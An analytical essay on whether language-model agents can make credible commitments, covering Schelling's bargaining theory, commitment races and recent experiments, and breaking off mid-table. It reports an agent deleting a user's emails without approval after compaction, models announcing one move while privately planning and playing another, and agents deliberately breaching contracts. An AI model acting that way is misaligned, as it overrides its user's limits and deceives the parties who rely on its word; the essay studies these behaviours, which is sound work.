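# Credible commitment by language-model agents, and whether commitment races can be tested

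## Commitment, credibility and the race to commit first

A commitment is a restriction an agent places now on what it can or will do later. It is credible when the other parties believe it and change their behaviour as a result. Loans, peace treaties and strike threats all depend on credible commitments. Economists and political scientists have studied such commitments since the 1950s, usually with firms, unions and nuclear states as examples. Programs built on language models have begun to act for people and companies, sometimes dealing with other such programs, and it is not obvious how much of the older theory applies to them.

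Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say a party has committed itself when reneging would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. Cheap talk is a message that binds nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. It can still be useful, as when two friends who both want to meet settle on a café by naming one. Cheap talk generally works better the more closely the parties' preferences agree, according to Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. In bargaining, preferences agree only in part, and a buyer would say "that is my final offer" whether or not it was true.

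### Why fewer options can be worth more

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling uses a house sale to explain the value of binding oneself. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell. Any price between the two figures suits both better than no deal, so each can hold out, hoping the other will give way. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can only sell at $16,000 or not sell.

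The bet helps the buyer only through its effect on the seller. Schelling noticed that she can respond by offering the third person a modest sum to release the buyer, and warning that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and the third person will collect nothing. The bargaining then continues between the seller and the third person. A buyer who had made the same bet with dozens of people would be much harder to release.

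Schelling found the same tactic in ordinary institutions, where a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to concede. Union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation to show management that they would lose their posts if they settled for less than they demanded. A company sends a purchasing agent with authority to pay at most $16,000, when the board cannot meet again for months.

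### The game of Chicken

Game theorists usually present the problem as Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below come from *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), lecture notes that use them for a crisis between two states. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
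|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Driver 1 does better by going straight if driver 2 swerves (1 rather than 0), and by swerving if driver 2 goes straight (−1 rather than −5). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither driver gains by changing alone. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in which both choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that driver 2 goes straight. Driver 1's expected payoff is then 1 − 6*p* from going straight and −*p* from swerving, and the two are equal at *p* = 1/5. When each driver goes straight one time in five, they crash 4% of the time and each has an expected payoff of −0.2.

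Nothing in the table favours either driver, but custom sometimes does. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) analyses a game similar to Chicken in which two people can each claim a valuable object or defer. He interprets its two lopsided equilibria as ownership, because if everybody expects one person to claim the object, the other does best to defer.

Where no custom decides who swerves, a commitment can. Suppose driver 2 pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of driver 1. This removes the column in which driver 2 swerves, so driver 1 must choose between −1 and −5, and swerves. Driver 2 gets 1, the best payoff in the table, compared with −0.2 from random play. Slantchev makes the same comparison for a state that burns the bridge behind its own army.

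All this assumes that driver 1 was watching. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When a buyer and seller bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. When they bargain by letter, the oath takes effect on signing, but the other party learns of it only on delivery, so both may swear to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Such incompatible commitments result from the verification delay, which is the time between one party binding itself and the other being able to confirm it. In Chicken, this delay can lead both drivers to throw away their steering wheels, which leaves only the outcome where each gets −5.

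Being able to throw out the wheel would help a driver if only that driver could do it, but when both can and the news is delayed, both can end up worse off. Suppose each driver has one chance to throw out the wheel unseen, and the news arrives before anyone has to steer. If the other driver does it with probability *q*, throwing out the wheel yields 1 − 6*q* on average. Keeping it yields −1 if the other driver has thrown theirs out and −0.2 if neither has, for an average of −0.2 − 0.8*q*. Throwing it out is therefore better as long as *q* is below 3/13, or about 23%. If both drivers settle at that probability, each expects about −0.38 and they crash one time in thirteen. When neither wheel could be removed, each expected −0.2 and they crashed one time in twenty-five.

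### What a commitment needs in order to work

The steering wheel works because four conditions hold together, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The party must actually have bound itself. A buyer who says he is determined not to pay more than $16,000 may not know what he would do if the seller refused, while the buyer with the bet only has to present the facts.

The committing party must also be unable to undo its commitment, or able to do so only at a prohibitive loss. It is tempted to back out when the time comes to perform, and Slantchev's remedy is to remove the tempting alternatives beforehand. The house buyer doesn't meet this condition if the seller can buy out his betting partner.

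The other side must also see the commitment and believe it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will contaminate the whole atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on its territory, but it has not yet told the Americans, so the machine cannot deter them. A commitment can also fail to deter because the other side knows about it but does not believe it. Slantchev gives the example of a leader used to totalitarian government, who may refuse to believe that a legislature really constrains a president.

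Finally, the other side must still be able to respond. Schelling borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident when the other party no longer could. A commitment leaves that last chance to the opponent. If the opponent has already made an irrevocable commitment of its own, or cannot meet the demand, neither side can prevent the conflict.

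### Threats, promises and conditions

Threats and promises both need commitment, but the party making them is tempted to back out at different moments. Slantchev points out that this party has to follow through, at a loss to itself, when a threat fails or when a promise succeeds. Threats and promises also differ in who should be able to release the party that is bound. A threat is worthless if its target can cancel it, whereas the recipient of a promise may waive it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which helps the corporation even though it sounds like a burden, because nobody would lend to it otherwise.

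Dafoe and colleagues also classify commitments in two other ways. A unilateral commitment needs only the party making it, while a multilateral one, such as a contract, takes effect when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment fixes an action regardless of what the others do, whereas a conditional one makes the action depend on what the others do or have committed to.

An unconditional commitment is enough to win in Chicken but achieves nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player commits to cooperating unconditionally, the other still does better by defecting. A player who can commit to cooperating if and only if the other cooperates leaves the other a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the other does better by cooperating.

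Dafoe and colleagues consider unilateral conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because the party must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Hammond and colleagues describe another, the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They call the ability to commit "dual-use" because the same technique can secure both a voting reform and a threat of annihilation.

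A commitment device prevents or penalizes breaking a commitment. Dafoe and colleagues call a device hard if it removes options, as burning one's boats does, and soft if it only attaches a penalty to them. The usual devices all have weaknesses. According to the review in *Conditional Recall* (2025), contracts never specify everything and are expensive to enforce, and reputation works only on patient parties whom others can monitor accurately. Letting others inspect a program's code helps little if its owner can change it afterwards.

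### The commitment race

If the first visible commitment wins, each party has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who choose only by expected consequences will be caught in a commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. Such agents give in to credible threats they already know about and gain by making threats of their own, so each wants the other to learn of its commitment before making one. Committing earlier gives no advantage if the other party then commits without having learned of it. The race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough, and two that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in a disaster for both. Kokotajlo was writing about future AI systems able to rewrite their own code, and labelled the argument "strong claims vaguely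 stated and weakly held".

### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model takes in text, called the context, and returns a continuation. It is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs from earlier calls has to be put back into the context. The scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that stores the history, assembles the context, calls the model and acts on the reply. A reply can be a message or a tool call, which is a request that the scaffolding executes to act on something outside the model, such as a bank account or a file. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for.

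Such an agent could take the place of Schelling's house buyer, with an instruction from its principal to pay no more than $16,000. The scaffolding sends the model this instruction and the seller's latest message, then delivers the model's counter-offer and adds it to the record. When the seller answers, the scaffolding makes a fresh call with the longer record as input. The negotiation is a series of separate calls, though to the seller it looks like one negotiator who remembers having made a final offer. Between any two calls, the principal can change the instruction or delete the offer from the record. Schelling's purchasing agent was credible because the board could not meet for months, a delay that this agent's principal does not face.

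Current models also differ in how they treat announcements. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three frontier models played six repeated games, with every agent stating a private intention, making a public announcement, and then acting. Some models treated the announcements as binding commitments and others treated them as cheap talk, which produced a gap in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Honesty also varied by game, with the same model keeping its word every time in one and breaking it almost every time in another. A seller who receives a "final offer" from such an agent therefore learns little about whether the agent will stick to it.

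Principals still have a motive to use agents for this purpose because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene.

Views differ on whether a language-model agent can make a credible commitment at all. On one view, the model cannot do so by itself, because whoever controls its input can always run it again with a different input. On another, training gives a model stable dispositions, which can bind it roughly as character binds a person. A third view places the commitment in the surrounding system, for instance in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. The taxonomy in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to place it there, since a simple automatic mechanism, separate from the agent's own reasoning, can be plain enough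 for outsiders to see how it will behave.

The other question is whether anyone can stage a commitment race with today's agents. Sceptics say the theory concerns agents that can truly bind themselves and that reason deeply about one another, so an experiment with present models would test something else. Others reply that an outside device can supply the binding. An experimenter could let two agents lock in numerical demands on a shared sum, delay telling each agent that the other has locked in, and count how often the demands together exceed the sum.

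## The view that a language model cannot commit by itself

The argument that a language model cannot commit by itself starts from its statelessness. Once the house buyer's agent has written "I will not go above $16,000", the call that produced the sentence is over, and nothing in the model carries the restriction forward to when the promise must be kept. The output of the next call depends on the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), the input and chance. Even if the input includes the promise, it is one line among many, and the model may not follow it. The model also owns nothing it could forfeit and cannot control the input to later calls. By this reasoning its promise is cheap talk, like the words of Schelling's buyer who merely says he is determined.

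OpenAI's documentation calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, says that programmers can write the model's earlier messages themselves. A model therefore cannot be sure whether it made a promise that appears in its input, or whether a promise it did make has been left out.

### How a promise lapses

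The record of a promise can disappear without anyone intending it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task nears the limit, the scaffolding replaces the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Summer Yue asked the agent program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction, according to a post of hers that Willison reproduced on his weblog. The agent began clearing the inbox while she typed messages telling it to stop.

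Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. Before compaction, their agent deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, it made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions, so the instruction's absence from the summary explains much of the problem but not all. In a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such standing instructions on average.

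Frontier models have the same problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave them programming tasks with three rules against cheating and repeatedly summarized their context. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as instructions about what to build. All these rules came from users, and nobody has run the same test on promises that an agent made to an outsider. But a commitment also restricts conduct, and these summaries tend to lose that kind of text.

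A principal who dislikes an output can discard it and ask again. Models sample their replies, so the same input can produce different ones, and OpenAI's interface lets a caller fork a conversation from an earlier response. Suppose an agent with its promise in its context breaks it in only 2% of calls. If the principal runs the call *n* times, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for *n* = 100. The seller sees only the reply the principal chooses to send, so a low breach rate in tests would reassure her only if she knew that the principal had called the model just once. Switching off the randomness would not help her much, because the principal could reword the input, and *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists sensitivity to small changes of wording among the persistent defects of these agents.

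The principal usually doesn't need to gamble, because it can issue new instructions. Anthropic's interface accepts a system message, which tells a model how to behave, partway through a conversation and gives it the same authority as the instructions at the start. "The limit is now $18,000" would be enough to change an ordinary obedient agent's limit. A smaller change may also work, since *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) reports that even subtle changes to a prompt can override existing constraints.

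Other people can also talk a model out of its promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed six models in a simulated office chat, where the assistant promised one person to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. In some episodes, a colleague with no authority to cancel the promise then told the assistant not to bother. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of these runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, compared with 31% and 17% when nobody had cancelled anything. The colleague did not need to offer an argument. It is somewhat reasonable for an office assistant to go along with a team member, and both models mostly checked with the person they had promised once a paragraph of policy stated who could cancel. A seller negotiating against a model might find it harder to talk the model out of a commitment, but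 would also try harder to do so.

### The Hangman result

A public promise is recorded in the conversation. Negotiators also make private decisions, such as the price at which they will walk away, and a language model can lose these between turns. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, using the game in which a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters.

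Let *H* be the public conversation so far and *x* the player's latest message. A public-only agent draws its reply from a probability distribution π(· | *H*, *x*) that depends only on *H* and *x*. In what Baldelli and colleagues call a private state interactive task, the agent silently picks a secret *s* from a set of possible secrets before play begins. The rules then determine the correct reply at each turn, *R*(*s*, *H*, *x*). An agent is consistent if all its replies are correct for a single *s*. It preserves secrecy if at least one other secret still fits the conversation until the rules themselves reveal the secret.

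Suppose the player has guessed *a* and *e*, and the board shows `_ a _ e`. The word could be "game" or "lake". The player now guesses *g*. If the host picked "game", it must fill in the first letter, and if it picked "lake", it must reply that there is no *g*. The conversation up to this point is identical in the two cases, so a public-only agent has the same distribution π in both, and π cannot assign probability 1 to both replies. If the agent answers at random, it will be wrong some of the time whichever word it picked. It could stay consistent by stating its word in the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

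The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. An agent that always played "game", or that derived its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule, would need no private memory, because a habit built into the weights is present at every call. Its replies would be consistent even though they depended only on the public conversation, and the player could not read the word off the transcript. Baldelli and colleagues prove only that consistency "must fail for some secret", meaning that the agent cannot keep to whichever of several secrets it picked, because a decision made during one call is lost.

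Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models on Hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a specific candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the conversation. A run counted as self-consistent if the model had not leaked its secret earlier, confirmed the candidate it revealed and rejected the rest. They ran each combination of agent, model and game 50 times.

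| Agent | Hangman, lowest to highest of four models | Diagnosis game, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All private reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, updated after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did little better than plain chat because they store and retrieve what has been said in the conversation, which never included the secret. In the last two rows, the scaffolding kept a short block of text hidden from the player and inserted it into the model's input at every turn. The figures are for the version in which the model rewrote the whole block each time. This worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning, at roughly a tenth of the length. It worked best when the scaffolding forced an update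 after every turn instead of leaving the choice to the model.

A negotiating agent that settles on a walk-away price in its private reasoning, without recording it, may therefore have a different price by the next offer. Public commitments are less vulnerable to this. An announced limit of $16,000 is part of *H*, and nothing in the theorem implies that a later call would ignore it. Since a commitment has to be visible to influence anyone, the Hangman result applies mainly to an agent's private decisions, including whether it intends to keep its public commitments.

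### Promises that fall due when nothing is running

Keeping a record of a promise is not enough if the model must act when nobody is calling it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define a turn as everything an agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control, including its tool calls and their results. They call a promise empty if it concerns something after the turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out. For example, a chatbot makes an empty promise if it offers to remind someone tomorrow but runs only when that person writes.

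Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent has no means of doing what it promises, as when it offers to send an email but has no email tool. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent is not running, and the agent cannot schedule a run. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act ("a colleague will call you back") but cannot give that person the task. All three depend on how the operator has set up the agent, so an observer who knows the set-up can detect them as soon as the agent makes the promise.

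The test used 293 requests that invite a promise, such as asking for a reminder, asking for a callback or asking the agent to remember something for next time. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters answered them with different sets of tools, and an automatic checker classified the replies. A reply also failed if it reported an action that had not happened, or if it promised something feasible without making the tool call that the promise required. The table gives results for a general-purpose assistant whose instructions did not mention what it could do between turns. The last two columns are shares of the promises the agents made.

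| Tools | Replies that failed | Temporal failures | Capability failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 54.8% | 43.9% |
| Scheduler and reminders | 14.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% |
| Memory across conversations | 28.8% | 59.5% | 3.8% |
| Tickets to a human team | 23.7% | 27.1% | 28.9% |

A scheduler, a tool that lets the agent run again, almost eliminates temporal failures. Memory does not prevent them, because an agent that will remember on Friday what it promised on Monday still does nothing unless something starts it. Models with a scheduler do not always use it. In 7.6% of the cases where a promise needed a tool call, the models promised but made no call, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that were asking the user for details. Telling the models in plain sentences when they would run cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had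 a scheduler.

The headline failure rate of 45.9% depends on the requests used. Tang and colleagues wrote about half of them from templates to cover kinds of request that existing collections lacked. On requests drawn from real voice-assistant and customer-support data, about one reply in four failed. The checker also flagged too many replies. If human annotators were right in every disagreement over a flagged reply, the headline rate would fall to about 31.5%.

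GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, although it also judged its own answers. It avoided failure mostly by admitting that it could not do what the user wanted, or by explaining how the user could do it instead. This improvement in honesty fits the structural argument well, since the stronger model has learned not to make promises that its set-up cannot support.

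In bargaining, this problem affects threats and promises to act more than promises to refrain. An agent that threatens to buy another house on Friday unless the seller accepts has to be running on Friday to do it. If it promises never to pay more than $16,000, it keeps that promise while it isn't running, but may break it the next time it is called. Even a scheduled threat depends on a new call that follows a stored instruction, and whoever controls the scaffolding can delete that instruction before Friday.

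### What is peculiar to models

Humans forget their promises, change their minds and let others persuade them, and firms replace their negotiators. If this ruled out commitment, no person or company could commit to anything. This objection defeats any version of the argument that rests on bad memory alone.

A principal can easily return a language-model agent to its state before it made a promise, or give a hundred copies of it the same offer and send in whichever one gives way. The seller would see no sign of either. An employer cannot do these things to a human negotiator. The employer can order her to break her word, but she will know that she gave it, and she may refuse, resign or tell the other side.

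A person who breaks a promise can also be sued or lose their reputation, whereas a model call ends with its output, so any penalty falls on the principal. Hammond and colleagues count a penalty only if it falls on the party that is bound. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) extends this idea to behaviour, conjecturing that an agent that knows someone can save, revert or duplicate it will not sustain, over long dealings, the caution and respect for its past words that permanent consequences produce. The paper presents the conjecture as unproven and accepts that it would fail if an agent could, with little effort, imitate such behaviour for as long as anyone was observing it.

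The promise may still be kept. A principal who values its reputation may leave the record alone, call the model once and let it do what it announced. The seller is then relying on the principal's character and reputation, and the model only passes on the principal's promise. Statelessness by itself does not make the later call erratic either. The same weights process every call, so a model that reads its own promise might respond to it more predictably than a person under stress would. The seller can use rates of promise-breaking in games to judge how far to trust that response, but not to predict what the model will read.

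### What memory repairs

Part of the argument is becoming outdated because developers have been giving models more memory. OpenAI can now store a conversation as a lasting object that later requests can continue. Baldelli and colleagues assumed that chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning between turns, which is no longer true of the newest systems. Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, and the caller sends these back with the next request. The interface rejects the request if the instructions, tools or messages before any block have changed. This rule, set out in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, covers all accounts on the company's most capable models and only newer accounts on some others.

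This is close to a record that nobody can secretly alter, but Anthropic built it to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it. A developer who has edited the conversation can choose to have the affected reasoning removed, and the request then goes through. The interface reports the removal only to the developer, so the seller doesn't find out about it.

Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring how memory affects the way models handle promises. They gave five of their models a ledger for recording each promise, the person it was owed to and whether it still stood, and showed each model its own ledger after every message. Without the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of promises that someone entitled to cancel them had already cancelled. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then lost track of it a few turns later. With the ledger, the rate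 fell to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma-4-12B.

The ledger also preserved mistakes. Without a policy on who could cancel promises, the models recorded 42% to 85% of messages from people without that authority as valid cancellations, and some dropped far more promises than before. A one-paragraph policy cut these false entries to zero for GPT-6 Luna and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, but Llama-3.1-8B still made them in 68% of cases. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

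So memory can prevent much of the forgetting, and memory with a clear rule can protect a promise from a meddling colleague, at least in the better models. Neither protects it from the operator, who stores the ledger and writes the rule. Wei and colleagues let a promise be released by the person it is owed to, anyone that person names, or anyone the operator's policy authorises. An operator can therefore escape a promise by editing a paragraph of the policy to authorise itself. This is easier than in Schelling's example, where the seller had to pay the buyer's betting partner to call off the bet.

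## The view that a model's dispositions can bind it

An operator can rewrite a model's ledger, its instructions and the record of what it said, but with most commercial models it cannot rewrite the weights. The case that a model's dispositions can bind it starts from this fact. Training determines how a model tends to respond to any given input, and every copy has the same tendencies, even one that has just started. If the model tends to keep any promise that appears in its context, that tendency constrains it at every call, even though the model has no memory of making the promise. Similarly, a lender who relies on a borrower's honesty doesn't need him to think about the loan every day, only to repay it when it is due.

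Because a model is easy to copy, a principal can pick whichever copy abandons its commitment, but copying also helps the other side. A seller with access to the same model can run a hundred copies before the deal and count how many keep the commitment, which is far more tests than she could run on a human buyer.

### How reliable a promise has to be

Suppose the buyer's agent promises to complete the purchase on Friday if the seller takes the house off the market until then. If the agent keeps the promise, she gains *g* compared with turning the offer down. If it breaks the promise, she loses *l*, because another buyer has gone elsewhere. Let *q* be the probability that the agent keeps its word. Relying on the promise then brings her *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l* on average, which is positive when

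*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

With a gain of $6,000 and a loss of $4,000, *q* must exceed 0.4, so she should rely even on an agent that breaks its word half the time. If she stood to lose $54,000 instead, *q* would have to exceed 0.9. Credibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the same agent can be credible in a small deal but not in a large one. In the first case, each extra ten percentage points of reliability is worth $1,000 to her. She might pass some of that on as a lower price, which would give the principal a reason to choose a reliable model.

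Rehearsals can settle the easy cases in relatively few trials. If the agent keeps its word in 60 of 100 trials, the true rate very probably lies between 0.5 and 0.7, which is above 0.4. To be 95% confident that *q* exceeds 0.99, she would need about 300 trials without a failure. Both estimates assume that the trials resemble the deal.

### The argument from resolute choice

A reliable disposition can also benefit the agent that has it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) proves this for a simple game. The first party accepts or rejects a contract. If it accepts, the second party either complies with the contract or exploits the first party. The first party gets *R* if the second complies, *S* if the second exploits it and *D* if there is no deal, with *R* > *D* > *S*. The second party also prefers a deal it complies with to no deal, but once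 the contract is in force, it earns at least as much by exploiting as by complying.

A performing party that reconsiders at every step will exploit whenever that pays more, so the other party will foresee this and refuse the contract. A resolute party chooses a complete plan at the outset and carries it out even when departing from it would pay more. If the other party can see the plan before deciding, it will agree only if the plan is to comply, so complying is the better plan. Sajja and Zimmermann compare this to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization". They suggest that a plan might become visible through past conduct, or because one AI agent can simulate another.

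In practice the accepting party will only have an estimate of the plan. If it believes the other party will comply with probability *q*, it should accept when *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* > *D*. This is the same as the seller's threshold, with *g* = *R* − *D* and *l* = *D* − *S*.

The proof requires that a party who accepts a deal and is then exploited end up worse off than with no deal. If an agent can cheat a little and still leave the other side better off than with no deal, the other side will accept anyway, so planning to cheat a little is at least as good for the agent as planning to comply. The theorem also explains why a principal would want a resolute agent, but it does not show that any language model is one.

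### Why threats are harder to support

The arithmetic for threats is similar. Suppose the agent announces that it will walk away from any price above $16,000, and the house is worth $14,000 to the seller. If she holds out for $17,000, she gains an extra $1,000 if the agent gives in and loses her $2,000 profit if it walks away. She should settle for $16,000 if the chance that it walks away is above 1/3. That threshold is lower than the 0.4 for the promise, but the agent is less likely to meet it.

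One reason is that carrying out the threat would hurt both parties. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so walking away from a price of $17,000 costs the principal $3,000, loses the seller a sale, and by then benefits nobody. A tendency to keep one's word favours carrying out the threat, but tendencies to serve the principal and to avoid harm both count against it. With a promise, concern for the other party at least favours keeping it.

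The other reason is a lack of evidence. A promise is tested every time it falls due, but a successful threat never has to be carried out. An agent could therefore make many successful threats without revealing how it behaves when someone resists. The seller would have to rely on rehearsals in which she resists.

### Announcements written by the experimenters

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured promise-keeping in six standard games for groups of three to five players. In one, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and in another they share a lake whose fish disappear if the group catches too many. The experimenters told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its move. They tested nine models on every possible combination of announcements. On average, the models departed from their announcements in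 56.6% of scenarios.

Shi and colleagues sorted these departures by their effects, assuming the other players kept their word. The last column shows how often the models made each type of departure, as a share of the scenarios where it was possible.

| Type | Model's own payoff | Group outcome | Share of chances taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
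| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

The high figure for win-win departures makes the headline rate less alarming. In one of the games, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. A player who has announced 5 when someone else has announced 2 would lose 4 by keeping to the announcement. Dropping to 2 earns 2 and leaves the lowest effort unchanged, so few people would call it a betrayal.

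Selfishly broken announcements matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, and some models seem to have ignored their announcements completely in the common-fund game, where a player always earns most by contributing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B each broke their announcement in 83% of cases at every group size. A model that never contributes would be expected to do so at that rate, because five of the six possible announcements were above zero. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, kept its announcement every time.

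The average model kept its word in 43.4% of scenarios, just above the threshold of 0.4 in the house example. Averages for individual models ranged from 31.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 70.6% for Qwen3-30B. The seller needs to know *q* for promises like the one she is considering. These figures would not help her much, because they mix harmless departures with selfish ones and depend on which games the experimenters chose.

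The experiment also provides evidence on whether a model has a stable policy. Shi and colleagues asked every question five times and took the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, and Qwen3-30B in only 22.2%. A principal who wanted a more convenient answer would therefore gain little by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, but might gain a good deal by asking Qwen3-30B again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent without being reliable, since it broke its announcements in 56.6% of scenarios and did so predictably.

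Another model graded the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually showed little or no recognition that the move contradicted the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly optimizing payoffs without reflection, though the written reasoning may omit some of what shaped the choice.

The models had not made these announcements themselves, so they may have had less reason to honour them. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is plausible for models that ignored their announcements, but a person might reasonably feel less bound by a promise that someone else had made on their behalf.

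### Announcements written by the models

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let models write their own announcements in repeated games, but the models still often broke them. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 15.3% in the effort game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game and 61.9% in a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost for the group.

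Where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. Statelessness does not easily explain these broken promises, because the agent's input contained both the plan and the announcement when it chose its final move, and it followed the plan. The agents seem to have had a fairly stable disposition to announce one thing and do another.

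GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements could have been predicted from its plans. There, it mostly changed its plan after reading what the others had announced.

Even with fixed weights, *q* changed as the games went on. In the common-fund game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and at most about one in ten by the end. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% by the fifth. By the later rounds, the input included the history of play, so a seller who tests only an agent's opening moves may learn little about how it behaves late in a negotiation.

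A high *q* can also be worthless. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do, but all five would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one in about 90% of cases. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, so they promised only what they would have done anyway. They now kept every promise and rated each other as far more trustworthy, but they ordered the same food and earned the same 2 points each as before.

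Credibility also depends on the listener. Llama-4-Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, compared with their 2.62. When it announced last, after hearing all the others, it did slightly worse. Announcements from the same Claude agents would have influenced Llama's order but not GPT-5.2's, though *q* was the same for both.

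### Contracts performed over time

One-round games leave out much of what makes a real promise hard to keep, such as changing costs and the order of payment and delivery. Sajja and Zimmermann included these in ContractSim, a two-stage game between a customer and a supplier. The two first negotiate a contract in ordinary language, such as one for catering. They then carry it out over eleven weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. Nobody enforces the contract, and the parties cannot renegotiate it.

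Sajja and Zimmermann measured breach separately from bargaining skill by giving fresh agents 180 ready-made contracts and matching them with programmed partners. They also used the programs as standards for judging the models. A "rational complier" earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. A "rational exploiter" pays or delivers nothing and takes what a complier provides. A "rational conditional complier" keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it.

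The table shows how often three frontier models broke the contract first when facing a conditional complier. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning to judge which breaches were deliberate. The last column applies the threshold above, which is equivalent to *l*/*g* < *q*/(1 − *q*).

| Role and model | Games with an unprovoked breach | Classified breaches judged deliberate | Largest loss worth risking per $1 of gain |
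|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | $0.11 |
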